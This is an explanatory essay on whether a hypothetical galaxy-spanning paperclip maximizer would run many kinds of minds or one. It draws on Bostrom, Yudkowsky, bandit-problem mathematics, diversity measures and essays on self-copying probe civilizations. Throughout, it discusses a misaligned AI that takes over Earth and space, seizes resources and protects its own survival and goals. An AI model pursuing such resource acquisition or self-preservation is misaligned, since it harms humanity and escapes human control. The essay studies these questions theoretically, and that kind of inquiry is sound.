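# Would a single-goal cosmic agent think in many ways or in one?

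## What a single-goal cosmic agent is and how its thinking could vary

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It judges every choice by the number of paperclips it expects to result. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about powerful agents whose goals have nothing in common with human ones, and they have mostly written about what such an agent would do to everyone else. A smaller debate concerns how its thinking would be organized. If the agent spread across many galaxies and used some of their matter for thinking, it might resemble a civilization of different minds that approach different problems in different ways, or it might run a vast number of copies of one well-tuned routine. Nobody has observed such an agent, so people in this debate draw on evidence from economics,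 research on group problem-solving, physics and ecology.

### The thought experiment

An early printed version appears in the philosopher Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips because its programmers made a mistake in its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space" into factories. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list. According to the same entry, many readers took the story to be about an AI that carried out a bad instruction. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose makers gave it a different goal and whose internal processes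 settled on an arbitrary one that nobody had asked for. The distinction matters a lot for preventing the outcome but less for how the agent thinks, because it ends up with one fixed goal on both readings.

A maximizer is an agent that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most of one fixed thing. Paperclips are only a placeholder for that thing, which could as well be decimals of pi. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Even an agent clever enough to settle galaxies could therefore have a pointless goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve a silly goal as well as a noble one.

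### Why it would need to think

An agent wants something terminally when it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumentally when it wants it only as a means to something else. (Bostrom writes "final" instead of "terminal".) People's wants can be hard to sort this way. They want money for what it buys, but they may want friendship both for itself and for what it brings. A paperclip maximizer's wants are simple to sort because only paperclips are terminal. Everything else it wants, including its own intelligence and survival, is instrumental.

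The Alignment Forum entry names life, love and variety as terminal values that humans have and the maximizer lacks. People would miss variety for its own sake, but a maximizer would not. If its thinking is varied, then either varied thinking yields more paperclips or the variety is a by-product that would take more resources to remove than to keep. So we can't conclude that a maximizer's thinking would be varied just because the alternative sounds dull.

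An agent needs little intelligence to bend wire, but it needs more to bend as much wire as possible out of all the matter within reach. In his essay *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, lists some of what this involves: better ways to extract and process raw materials, interplanetary missions, energy to power them, and enough intelligence to coordinate all of it. He also wonders whether lighter elements could be fused into iron economically.

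Bostrom argues more generally that certain intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources, some of which could go into backups and defences. Philosophers dispute how far this generalizes to goals picked at random. The argument is easiest to make for an open-ended goal like making paperclips, since the agent can turn every extra ton of matter into more of what it wants. But even a modest goal can lead to a lot of work. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and it would continue for as long as it had no better use for the resources.

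Bostrom notes a limit to the argument, which is that an agent has reason to acquire only the thinking whose benefit to its goal outweighs the resources it uses. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A maximizer that had learned everything useful about paperclips might similarly cut back, though it would still want to remember how to defend them. How much of its matter an agent would use for thinking also depends on its goal. The Alignment Forum entry describes an AI whose goal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and which might convert all available mass into computer processors. A paperclip maximizer would have less reason to do this, because any matter it used for thinking could have been made into paperclips.

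### What "cosmic" adds

Much of this would apply to a maximizer confined to one planet, but spreading through space changes the amounts involved. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Once the agent has built and launched one working probe, that probe's descendants can settle a large part of the observable universe. Physics limits how far they can spread. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the part that anyone starting from here could ever influence, and derives from it and related limits what a spacefaring civilization could achieve. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomical survey of cosmic distances, puts the number of stars within one such limit, those that our radio signals will ever pass, at about 2 × 10²¹, ten billion times the 200 billion or so stars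 of the Milky Way.

An agent with 10²¹ stars could devote one star in a million to a research programme too large for a planet-bound agent to consider, and still have nearly everything left for paperclips. It might still not find the research worth doing.

Signals between galaxies can also take millions of years. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Milky Way's own group, is about six million light years away. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that the expansion of space limits the two galaxies to about 2,770 messages, counting both directions, before the end of time.

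All of this assumes that the agent has no serious competitors. Bostrom admits that the reasoning gets complicated, in ways not yet well understood, if a superintelligence suspects that others like it exist.

### Four things "varied thinking" can mean

One person can find endless variety in a population of minds while another finds endless repetition in it, and both can be right if they are counting different things.

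Here, a design is the program or the weights (the numerical settings a system learns in training) that determine how a mind works. A copy is one running instance of a design, with its own inputs and memory.

*Design variety* is the number of different mind designs running. *Role variety* is the number of different jobs the running minds do, whether or not they share a design. *Content variety* is how much the minds' thoughts, beliefs and memories differ. *Cultural variety* is how much groups differ in the habits and beliefs their members learn from one another.

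A thousand copies of one theorem-proving program, each given a different theorem, share one design. They have a thousand different contents, since each copy is thinking about a different theorem and after a while has different memories. On an ordinary way of counting jobs, they have one role, proving theorems. They have no culture, because they never talk to each other.

Small changes to the example can change one count without changing others. If three hundred of the copies check proofs instead of finding them, the population has two roles but still only one design. Alternatively, all the copies could keep finding proofs but be split into two halves that cannot communicate, with the members of each half teaching one another their tricks. If one half comes to favour proof by contradiction and the other comes to dislike it, there are two cultures but still one design. Conversely, ten quite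 different programs that all compute the same digits of pi have ten designs between them but, as far as their results go, one content.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) uses a conscious chess computer to illustrate the difference between a mind's design and the content of its thoughts. The computer plays game after game without feeling that it is repeating itself, because the opponents and positions keep changing. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run. The games are as varied as before, but it now sees the same position evaluator and the same sorting step in every game it has enjoyed.

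Ecologists face the same problem when they measure the diversity of a forest. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes a measure that can give the number of distinct functional groups, lineages or genetic sequences in a community, depending on which kind of similarity the ecologist chooses, and these numbers need not agree.

### How to count types

Even after settling what counts as a type, a plain tally can mislead. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of the subject, objects that the number of species present makes no distinction between a rare species and a common one. The usual remedy is the effective number of types: the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity as the actual mix. If p is the share of the population that belongs to each type, the effective number is

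exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the types. The part inside the brackets is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the type of a mind drawn at random. Taking the exponential turns that uncertainty back into a number of types.

If 1,000 minds are divided equally among ten designs, each design has 100 copies and a share of 0.1. Each design contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 0.230, and the ten contributions add up to 2.303. The exponential of that sum is 10. When the shares are equal, the formula gives the number of types.

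Now suppose that 991 of the minds share one design and the other nine each have a different one. The common design contributes −0.991 × ln 0.991, about 0.009. Each rare design contributes −0.001 × ln 0.001, about 0.0069, so the nine together contribute 0.062. The total is 0.071, and its exponential is about 1.07, so for most purposes the population has barely more than one design, even though ten are running.

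The formula belongs to a family called the Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives their general form as (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a small q gives more weight to rare types and a large q gives more weight to dominant ones. At q = 0 the result is a plain count of types, which is 10 in both cases. The entropy version is the limit as q approaches 1. At q = 2 the lopsided population scores 1.02. According to *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), political scientists use the q = 2 version as the Laakso–Taagepera index, and the sum inside it is the Herfindahl index used in economics.

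The first problem with applying this to minds is that the basic formula treats any two types as completely different. Ten designs that differ by one line of code would score the same 10 as ten designs with nothing in common. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, uses US census data on industries to show how much this can matter. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960. But when he discounted for overlap in the occupations that the industries employed, diversity fell steadily from 1900 onward, with values between 10 and 4. The economy had more industries, but the kinds of workers they employed were more alike. A maximizer's designs could easily become more numerous and more alike in the same way.

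The other difficulty is deciding what p is a share of. Counting individuals is natural for people but awkward for software. Bostrom points out that artificial agents might swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own architecture, until the population is more of a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. In his 2003 paper he also allows that efficiency might favour putting the computing power into a single giant intellect. One could count shares of computing power instead, which can change the result considerably. If each of the nine rare minds in the lopsided example had a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary copy, the effective number of designs would rise from 1.07 to about 5.7.

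Variety can lie within places or between them. Van Dam uses the result from ecology that total diversity equals the average diversity within each place multiplied by the diversity between places. If ten equally populated galaxies each run a single design of their own, diversity is 1 within galaxies and 10 between them. If every galaxy runs the same ten designs in equal numbers, diversity is 10 within galaxies and 1 between them. The total is 10 in both cases, but in the first, an observer within one galaxy would find only one design.

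### The three answers

People who have thought about the inside of a cosmic maximizer give three main answers.

- Monotony: the agent will search for the most efficient methods, use the best one it has found over and over, and spend less and less on looking for a better one as the search stops paying.
- Variety: the work is so large and the surroundings so unpredictable that the agent will do best with many unlike minds, which may in time form something like communities.
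- A few designs in many copies: since copying a mind costs almost nothing once it exists, the agent will perfect a small number of designs and run each in huge numbers, so that the copies differ in their jobs and memories much more than in how they work.

People disagree on four questions about how such an agent would think. Is specialization still useful when any mind can be copied along with everything it has learned? Do hard problems require different kinds of thinkers who debate one another, or can one very good thinker come up with alternative views by itself? What happens to central control and shared habits when the parts of the agent are millions of light years apart? Does a larger system think more varied thoughts, or only more thoughts of the same kind?

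## Why its thinking might become monotonous

The argument for monotony comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who made it in passing while writing about human values. He argued that an intelligent being need not share our dislike of repetition. He agreed that it needs to explore, because a mind that never tried anything new would miss too much. But it doesn't need to enjoy exploring, and an agent that explores only to get more paperclips will eventually have better uses for its resources than exploring.

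### The argument in steps

Exploration means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation means using the best option known so far. A diner explores by trying a new restaurant and exploits by returning to a favourite. An agent with limited resources has to divide them between the two.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that devotes some of its resources to searching for more efficient ways to make paperclips or harvest stars. The rest go to harvesting and manufacturing, though manufacturing might not start until after a long period of harvesting. For this work, the agent uses the most efficient method it has found until it finds a better one.

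Searching for improvements is very valuable at the start, because each improvement applies to all the work still to come. Suppose 10²¹ stars lie ahead of the agent and a research project would raise its yield by one part in a billion. The project would then add as many paperclips as a trillion stars would provide.

Yudkowsky expects the returns to diminish, though. An agent is likely to find the large, easy improvements early. Paperclips of a fixed size also each need a certain amount of matter, so an agent that already turns 99% of its matter into paperclips can gain only about 1% more from any discovery. The supply of unused matter also shrinks, so each improvement applies to less. When a million stars remain, an improvement of one part in a billion is worth a thousandth of a star. Yudkowsky wonders in an aside whether people similarly tolerate repetition better as they age because they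 have less time left to use what they discover.

So the agent spends less and less of its time thinking and more of it making paperclips by the best method it has found. Yudkowsky adds that it need not search by trial at all, because it can often compare methods by abstract reasoning, using fewer resources than it would take to build them. An outside observer would then see very little experimentation even during the search.

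He widened the claim in *Value is Fragile*, also from January 2009. An expected utility maximizer scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would do a limited amount of efficient exploration and then mostly repeat the best thing they had found. He reaches a similar conclusion for goals less dull than making paperclips, imagining a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom and replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He gives no calculation in either essay, and "vast majority" depends on a way of counting possible agents that he doesn't specify.

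### A galaxy of cheesecake

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, they distinguish what curiosity does in people from how it feels. The useful part of what it does is estimating the value of information, which is how much better the agent's later choices would be if it found something out.

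Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could notice that investigating oddities sometimes leads to useful discoveries, estimate how often, and adopt a policy. It might always investigate a mysterious squawk, but investigate discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy based on the results, much faster than evolution adjusted human instincts. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of looking into something odd for no particular reason, even though a person who digs up a strange patch of earth out of curiosity occasionally finds treasure. Their agent explores its surroundings and sets aside time for topics that seem unimportant because doing so has led to useful discoveries before. They make the same point more briefly in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, comparing the agent to chess programs,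 which win without any drive to win.

The main example is an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. Unlike an agent that wants titanium cubes, it can't work out in advance exactly what it is aiming for, so it has to try different cheesecakes. It might spend its first million years using up one whole galaxy to make them, never repeating a recipe. It would also explore every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once the expected gains from further tasting were infinitesimal, it would switch all at once to turning the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

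As the example shows, the argument allows for a lot of exploration. One galaxy in a billion is a tiny share of the agent's resources, but it could still contain hundreds of billions of stars. Anyone who visited that galaxy during the first million years would see an enormous variety of activity and might well conclude that the agent loved novelty, even though it would be following a single recipe in every other galaxy at almost any later time.

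Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake, and they allow that training might leave an AI with some liking for exploration itself. But they think such an AI might well replace this drive with a more efficient calculation. That seems right if the agent regards the drive only as a means to something else. If exploration is one of the agent's final goals, the agent has a reason to keep the drive, but then it is no longer a maximizer with a single fixed goal.

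### The mathematics of trying options

Statisticians study this trade-off with the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, an old term for a slot machine. An agent faces several levers, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. The agent pulls one lever at a time, sees whether it pays, and tries to collect as many payouts as possible over T pulls.

Suppose there are two levers, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The agent loses a tenth of a payout on average each time it pulls the worse one, so it would like to stop. But it can't be sure which is worse. The better lever can have an unlucky start, and an agent that abandons it too early may lose a tenth of a payout on nearly every later pull.

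Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how much testing this requires. Their result covers any policy that does well whatever the success rates happen to be. When T is large, such a policy must pull the worse lever at least about

ln T / KL

times, and some policies come close to this minimum. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly pulls of the worse lever produce evidence that it isn't as good as the better one. For success rates p and q it is

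KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula follows from a rough argument. If a lever really had a success rate of 0.6, the chance that it would look like a 0.5 lever after n pulls is about e^(−n·KL), which shrinks quickly as n grows. Wrongly dismissing a good lever could leave the agent using a worse one for nearly all of its T pulls, so it wants the chance of that mistake to be at most about 1/T. Setting e^(−n·KL) equal to 1/T gives n = ln T / KL.

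For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing it by 0.0204 gives about 677 pulls of the worse lever. The logarithm of a trillion is twice as large, so an agent with a million times as many pulls needs to test the worse lever only twice as many times, or about 1,354. The share of its pulls that go to the worse lever falls from about one in 1,500 to about one in 740 million.

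This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's prediction. A policy that comes close to Lai and Robbins's minimum keeps testing the worse lever, because ln T keeps growing, but it does so at longer and longer intervals. The cheesecake agent, by contrast, stops testing for good. This difference hardly matters for monotony, since testing takes up a share of the agent's activity that shrinks toward zero.

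The result depends heavily on how many options there are and how alike they are. Suppose the agent had a thousand levers with a success rate of 0.5 and one with 0.6. It would need to pull each of the thousand about 677 times, so searching would take up about 677,000 of its first million pulls. This figure is rough because the formula is accurate only when the total number of pulls is large. Over a trillion pulls, the same thousand levers would take about 1.35 million, which is again a negligible share.

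Near-ties also take longer to settle. If the rates are 0.59 and 0.6, the agent has to pull the worse lever about 133,000 times in a trillion instead of 1,354, though it loses only a hundredth of a payout on average with each of those pulls. If two methods are exactly equally good, the agent has no mathematical reason to prefer either, so some variety could survive.

### When the options change or never run out

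The levers in this problem never change, which is a strong assumption. An agent that tests the worse lever 1,354 times in a trillion pulls goes an average of 740 million pulls between tests, and the gaps grow over time. If the neglected lever became the better one, the agent might not notice for a very long time.

In a 2011 paper, Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines analysed levers whose success rates change abruptly at unknown moments. They found that even a few possible changes make the unavoidable losses grow roughly with the square root of T instead of its logarithm. To limit its losses, the agent has to keep checking levers it would otherwise have abandoned.

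When the changes never stop, the agent keeps checking at the same rate. Suppose for simplicity that a single pull reveals a lever's current success rate exactly, and that once every 10,000 pulls, on average, the neglected lever goes from 0.1 worse than the current favourite to 0.1 better. Each check before the change loses a tenth of a payout on average, so an agent that checks every k pulls loses 0.1/k per pull by checking. It also misses each change for about k/2 pulls, which loses another 0.1 × k/20,000 per pull. The total loss is smallest when k is about 141, so the agent uses 0.7% of its pulls for checking. That share is the same in the first million pulls and the last. Over a trillion pulls it comes to about 7 billion checks, compared with 1,354 for levers that stay fixed.

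Even with an unlimited supply of untried levers, the agent can do well by settling on one. Suppose that a new lever's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can drop each lever the first time it fails and settle on the first one that succeeds m times in a row. A new lever has a 1/(m + 1) chance of doing this, so the agent drops about m levers, with one failure each, before it settles. The lever it settles on will fail about once in every m pulls, or about T/m times over T pulls. The total number of failures, about m + T/m, is smallest when m is the square root of T.

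So with a million pulls, the agent discards about 1,000 levers, and the search takes about 7,500 pulls, or 0.75% of the total. With a trillion pulls, it discards about a million levers, and the search takes about 14 million pulls, or 0.0014%. The agent tries far more levers than in the fixed case, and more as its horizon grows, but it spends a shrinking share of its time on them. A better strategy would not change this much. Donald Berry and colleagues showed in 1997 that, for large T, even the best possible strategy has at least √2 × √T failures, compared with about 2 × √T for the simple one above.

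This last result assumes that success rates can't exceed 1, so there is eventually little left to gain. If there were always much better methods to find, the search could stay worthwhile, but the limit on matter makes that unlikely for making paperclips. The possibility of change is therefore the more serious weakness in the argument. The properties of iron don't change, so the agent should be able to settle on a way to bend wire, but its local problems might keep changing. People who expect variety rely heavily on that possibility.

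### Is boredom useful to any agent?

Critics of Yudkowsky have mostly argued about boredom. Tim Tyler repeatedly objected on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts many of Yudkowsky's essays, that boredom is a "universal instrumental value", meaning that agents with almost any goal would find it useful. He argued that goal-seeking systems often get stuck repeating an action, and that science, engineering and space travel all require an agent to try different things. Tyler saw boredom as the signal that local opportunities have run out. The gold-mining agent in his example would never tire of digging holes, but it would tire of unproductive research.

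On this view, the maximizer in *In Praise of Boredom* stops being bored only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which it has already exhausted the search. Tyler argued that a maximizer would not exhaust the search soon, because learning how to expand through a galaxy requires galaxy-scale experiments, which inevitably take a very long time.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He grants that every agent faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but describes human boredom as only one way of handling it, and not the most efficient. Evolution gave people a liking for novelty because exploring was useful, but novelty has since become one of their terminal values. People don't mind that breathing is repetitive, and scientists don't tire of changing their beliefs in response to evidence, but players do tire of the same video game level, even if the colour of the pixels changes.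 People want a steady trickle of things that teach them something new, at a level somewhere between breathing and reasoning as such. When Tyler pressed the point, Yudkowsky answered that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation yields nothing like this preference.

A lot of the disagreement comes from using "boredom" in two senses. Tyler means a tendency to stop doing things that are no longer useful, which an efficient maximizer would surely have. Yudkowsky means a desire for novelty that continues after novelty has stopped being useful, which an efficient maximizer would lack. The remaining disagreement is about how long exploration stays useful, which is a factual question. Tyler's point about galaxy-sized experiments is a fair reason to think it could stay useful for a long time, but not that it would do so forever.

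Another LessWrong commenter objected to *Value is Fragile* by pointing to Lévy flights. A Lévy flight is a random path of mostly short steps with an occasional very long one, so the searcher covers one area closely and then leaves for somewhere far away. The commenter wrote that both fruit flies and the coast guard search this way because it is mathematically optimal. On this account, boredom approximates the best way of exploring, and a superintelligence would approximate it more closely and therefore have better boredom.

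Lévy flights suit a searcher that doesn't know where its targets are and keeps no map of where it has been. A maximizer with good records could usually do better. Even where the pattern is optimal, it describes how to move during a search, not how much time to spend searching. A fruit fly has to look for food every day because it eats what it finds, but an agent that discovers a better way to refine iron can use it forever.

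The same commenter suggested, more interestingly, that some undecidable problems might bear on filling the universe with paperclips. These are classes of mathematical problem that no single program can solve in every case, so an agent that needed answers to them would never run out of new mathematics. A third participant replied that an agent seldom needs the general solution and can often arrange things so that the hard cases never arise.

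He also drew the best evidence in the exchange for monotony from games. Beginners at a game have few coherent strategies and intermediate players have many, but the number falls again near perfect play. The strategies that remain form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chess databases of perfect endgame play contain baffling moves with none of the ideas that people enjoy in chess. The video game *Elden Ring* offers even a master player hours of challenges, but people have finished it in under seven minutes, largely by running through a few doors and exploiting a movement bug.

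These examples show that optimal behaviour can be much less varied than good behaviour. But games have fixed rules, so they are similar to the levers that never change. Makers of online games often revise the rules to stop players from settling on one strategy, and the variety then returns.

Competition could have a similar effect. One reader of *Value is Fragile* pointed out that Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns an agent that no longer has to compete. He compared animals that seem to tolerate tedium, such as spiders and sea urchins, with animals that suffer from it, such as parrots and dogs. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives and narrow habitats, while the second live longer and have to learn about changing surroundings. The comparison is informal, and he noted exceptions such as alligators, but it fits the result for changing levers. Being prone to boredom helps a maximizer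 without rivals only if something else keeps changing its surroundings.

### Loops in working agents

In an essay on the different outcomes that people call AI doom, John David Pressman, who has built AI agents, describes how a language model can get stuck repeating itself. The model predicts each word from the words before it, so one repetition makes another more likely, and it can end up producing the same word indefinitely. Pressman expects that any working agent built on such a model will need a mechanism to break these loops. He suggests that boredom in general may be a way to prevent loops over several timescales, or else a drive that increases exploration when learning falls too low.

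Pressman thinks AI successors to humanity would almost certainly have some version of this. He puts the chance at about 90%, with a question mark, because people wouldn't value every version. In a comment under his own essay, Yudkowsky rated the chance of a humanlike taste for novelty as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximizer. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Pressman is forecasting the systems people are likely to build. He doubts the first of them will be paperclip maximizers, though he accepts that such an agent is possible.

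Loop prevention is a good reason to expect that a maximizer's thinking won't get stuck, but it has less bearing on whether the agent will choose to repeat itself. Repetition can defeat a goal, as when a model writes one word forever, or serve it, as when a factory makes identical paperclips forever. A competent agent would need to tell these cases apart and would want its safeguard to interrupt only the repetition that defeats its goal.

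A comment under the post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* says that an agent learns to explore if and only if exploring earns more reward in its training environment. If that is right, curiosity is a skill like any other, and how much of it a maximizer would keep depends on how much it can still learn from its surroundings.

### Whether the searchers are alike

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest as a prediction about what the agent would produce. It also gives a good reason to expect the agent to use a shrinking share of its resources for searching, as long as its problems stay fixed. Neither prediction settles whether the minds that do the searching resemble one another. The story allows the cheesecake agent to run its research galaxy with either a billion copies of one design or a billion different designs.

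The answer also depends on which computation is counted. Suppose that, late in its history, an agent uses 99% of its computing power to run a single factory controller and the remaining 1% for research, split equally among 100 different designs. Weighted by computing power, the effective number of designs is about 1.1 for the whole agent and 100 for the research part alone. Which figure matters depends largely on whether running a factory counts as thinking.

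If the argument works for methods of bending wire, it might seem to work for methods of thinking too, which would close the gap. The agent would try different designs of researcher, find out which makes the most discoveries, and copy that one.

But the bandit problem assumes that the reward from one lever doesn't depend on how often the agent has pulled the others. Wire-bending is roughly like that, since the millionth machine of the best type makes as many paperclips as the first. Research may be different, because a second copy of the best researcher, given the same problem and information, may find only what the first one found. A worse researcher who looks elsewhere could then add more. The agent could avoid some of this waste without changing the design, by giving each copy a different problem or starting point. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of what a mind can discover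 comes from its design, and Yudkowsky doesn't address that in his argument.

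## Why its thinking might stay varied

The argument that a single-goal agent would think in only one way is strongest if the agent's problems stay the same. Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT who writes the blog *Structure and Guarantees*, thinks a paperclip maximizer should expect new problems and prepare for them by spreading many different minds through space. Arun reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a society of paperclip-making machines that compete and evolve. Both think a dull goal could produce an interesting world, though their arguments support some kinds of variety much better than others.

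### From unknown threats to local minds

Chlipala starts from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals tend to share some strategies. Writers on AI usually consider this convergence dangerous because the shared strategies include seizing resources. Chlipala proposes that filling space with diverse intelligence is another shared strategy.

Chlipala's first reason is that paperclips are almost useless against a new threat. An agent that received its goal today would know little about the universe, and trouble could come from nature or from rivals it had never met. Chlipala compares this with the evolution of intelligence. Instinct serves an animal well in familiar conditions, but not in a new kind of ice age. Such surprises recur over thousands of years, so evolution gradually favoured animals that could understand new problems. A maximizer would also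 need flexible minds, and Chlipala doubts that a mind built narrowly for paperclips would suffice. He admits that a badly specified maximizer might ignore these risks.

One enormous brain could perhaps supply all this flexibility, so Chlipala next asks where the thinking should happen. Computer designers often put computation near the information it uses, because sending information a long way is slow or takes a lot of resources. High-frequency traders, for example, pay to keep their computers near the exchanges. A maximizer has the same problem on a larger scale, since danger could appear almost anywhere and a region under attack might not survive long enough to receive instructions. Chlipala borrows an example from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which tiny robots spread secretly through space and wait for a signal to attack. Defending against them would take a capable mind nearby.

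Chlipala then argues that these scattered minds would be individuals. For him, an individual is a system whose parts cooperate so well that we can nearly always treat it as pursuing one goal. We can usually understand what a person is doing without modelling their cells, but we can't understand a society without modelling its members, because they often assert themselves. Long signal delays prevent close cooperation, so distant regions would act as separate individuals even if one agent had made them all. They would also hold different beliefs, because news would reach them at different times. Participants in a financial market can disagree for the same reason about whether a trade has happened. Between galaxies such a disagreement could last millions of years, and a small difference in information could call for a very different plan.

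Chlipala's last step is about saving resources. A mind with only the abilities its region requires could make routine decisions with algorithms that use fewer resources than those of a mind carrying everything the agent had ever learned. Regions differ, so the trimmed minds would differ too. He expects that if two factions competed, the one that fitted its minds to local conditions would tend to win.

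On this argument, how much variety to expect depends on the environment. Chlipala expects more individuals in a given volume of space when threats require faster responses, and more differences among them when their surroundings differ more. In a quiet and uniform universe, we should expect fewer minds and more similar ones.

The arguments about location and delay imply content variety, meaning many separate minds with different information. Only the argument about trimming implies design variety, so someone could accept everything before it and still expect the same design in every galaxy.

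### Different software on purpose

Arun thinks the machines might cooperate almost perfectly if they all ran identical software. He also considers a system that deliberately runs different software in different machines, lets the approaches compete and keeps whatever works best, so that the machines evolve.

He expects some of the machines to learn to cooperate, and perhaps to form lasting partnerships and communities. They might develop states that affect behaviour as love, friendship, tribalism and hatred do, whether or not they feel anything. He suggests that they might even need play and art to keep thinking creatively. His model is life on Earth, where evolution selected only for reproduction but still produced friendship and music.

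But competition can also destroy variety. Suppose ten designs start out equally common and one of them multiplies 1% faster per generation than the others. After about 680 generations it makes up 99% of the population, and the effective number of designs has fallen from 10 to about 1.08. The population stays varied only if new designs keep appearing, different designs win in different places, or designs do better when they are rare. Earth has all three conditions. A maximizer would have to decide whether arranging them would yield enough extra paperclips.

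A single-goal agent might keep its thinking varied because identical minds have identical weaknesses. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an enemy destroy every copy. An agent that uses one design everywhere has a 1% chance of losing everything. If it instead divides its territory equally among 100 designs, and their flaws are unrelated, its chance of losing everything is close to zero.

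But the expected loss is 1% of the territory in both cases, and a maximizer cares only about the expected number of paperclips. Spreading the risk therefore helps it only if the survivors can do something useful, such as retaking the lost territory or learning from the failure. They often could, so a maximizer with enemies would have good reason to run more than one design.

### When copying replaces the goal

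Arun also asks whether a central authority would keep enforcing the goal. He expects natural selection to take over without one. One machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, while another might save material by making smaller paperclips. The machines that copied themselves most effectively would eventually dominate, and paperclip-making could become an inherited habit that no longer served them.

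A writer on LessWrong gives another reason rivals might outcompete a faithful maximizer. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and the agent would have to translate it into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changed. Competitors that pursued power directly could skip this work. The usual reply is that a maximizer can do science and collect computing power for now, and make paperclips later.

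If selection did displace the goal, the machines would no longer be a single-goal agent but many agents with goals of their own. Their variety would be evidence only of what might follow a maximizer's failure, so this part of Arun's picture doesn't help show that a working maximizer would think in varied ways.

Selection might not displace the goal at all, and readers of the short story *The Last Paperclip* disagreed about whether it would. The story tries to make the best case that a universe run by a maximizer would at least be interesting, though its author doesn't recommend building one. The maximizer escapes the solar system and spreads across billions of light years. Most of its probes make paperclips, while others explore, fight, or herd the clouds of finished paperclips to keep them from collapsing under their own gravity. Distant parts of the agent prefer different probe designs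 and sometimes fight "pseudo religious wars" over them, but they stop before the fighting obviously threatens the mission. Probes in a burnt-out galaxy rebuild themselves until they look very different from the original plan.

The probes in the story therefore differ in role and design while sharing a goal, though its author was free to decide how they behaved. Near the end, when matter runs short, the probes turn one another into paperclips, usually sparing whichever has made more paperclips. One reader thought natural selection would obviously take over at this point, because probes that put survival first would kill the rest.

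Another reader replied that evolution needs much more than a population of things that copy themselves. The copies must differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they reproduce. There must also be enough generations for the differences to add up, and the reader said exponential growth could fill the universe within a few. Evolution can also stall, cycle or end in extinction. Researchers who try to evolve programs on computers often find that novelty disappears and the population settles into something boring.

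A simple calculation suggests that the expansion would take too few generations for faster-copying mutants to become common. Suppose a million machines each put 10% of their effort into paperclips and 90% into copying, so their numbers grow by a factor of 1.9 per generation. They will reach 10²¹, one for every star, after about 54 generations. Now suppose one of the original million is a mutant that puts only 9% into paperclips, so its descendants grow by a factor of 1.91. When the expansion ends, they will make up about 1.3 machines in every million. If the mutant made no paperclips, its descendants would still make up only about 16 in a million.

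The first mutant's descendants would need about 2,600 generations to reach half the population, so for a takeover to happen, machines would have to keep wearing out and replacing one another for a long time after the expansion. But this calculation treats the machines as one well-mixed population, and small advantages might matter more in a race to reach unclaimed stars.

### Changing the design but keeping the goal

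Arun thinks that with a central controller, the civilization would be more like a single organism, whose parts all serve the whole as a body's cells do. Copying errors would still occur, and some parts would go rogue, as cancer cells do. The controller would eliminate many of them but might tolerate others because removing them would take more resources than they used. A small ecosystem of rogue machines could then survive in or around the organism. Arun compares this with the hypothesis that some viruses began as pieces of cellular genetic material that escaped and became able to copy themselves.

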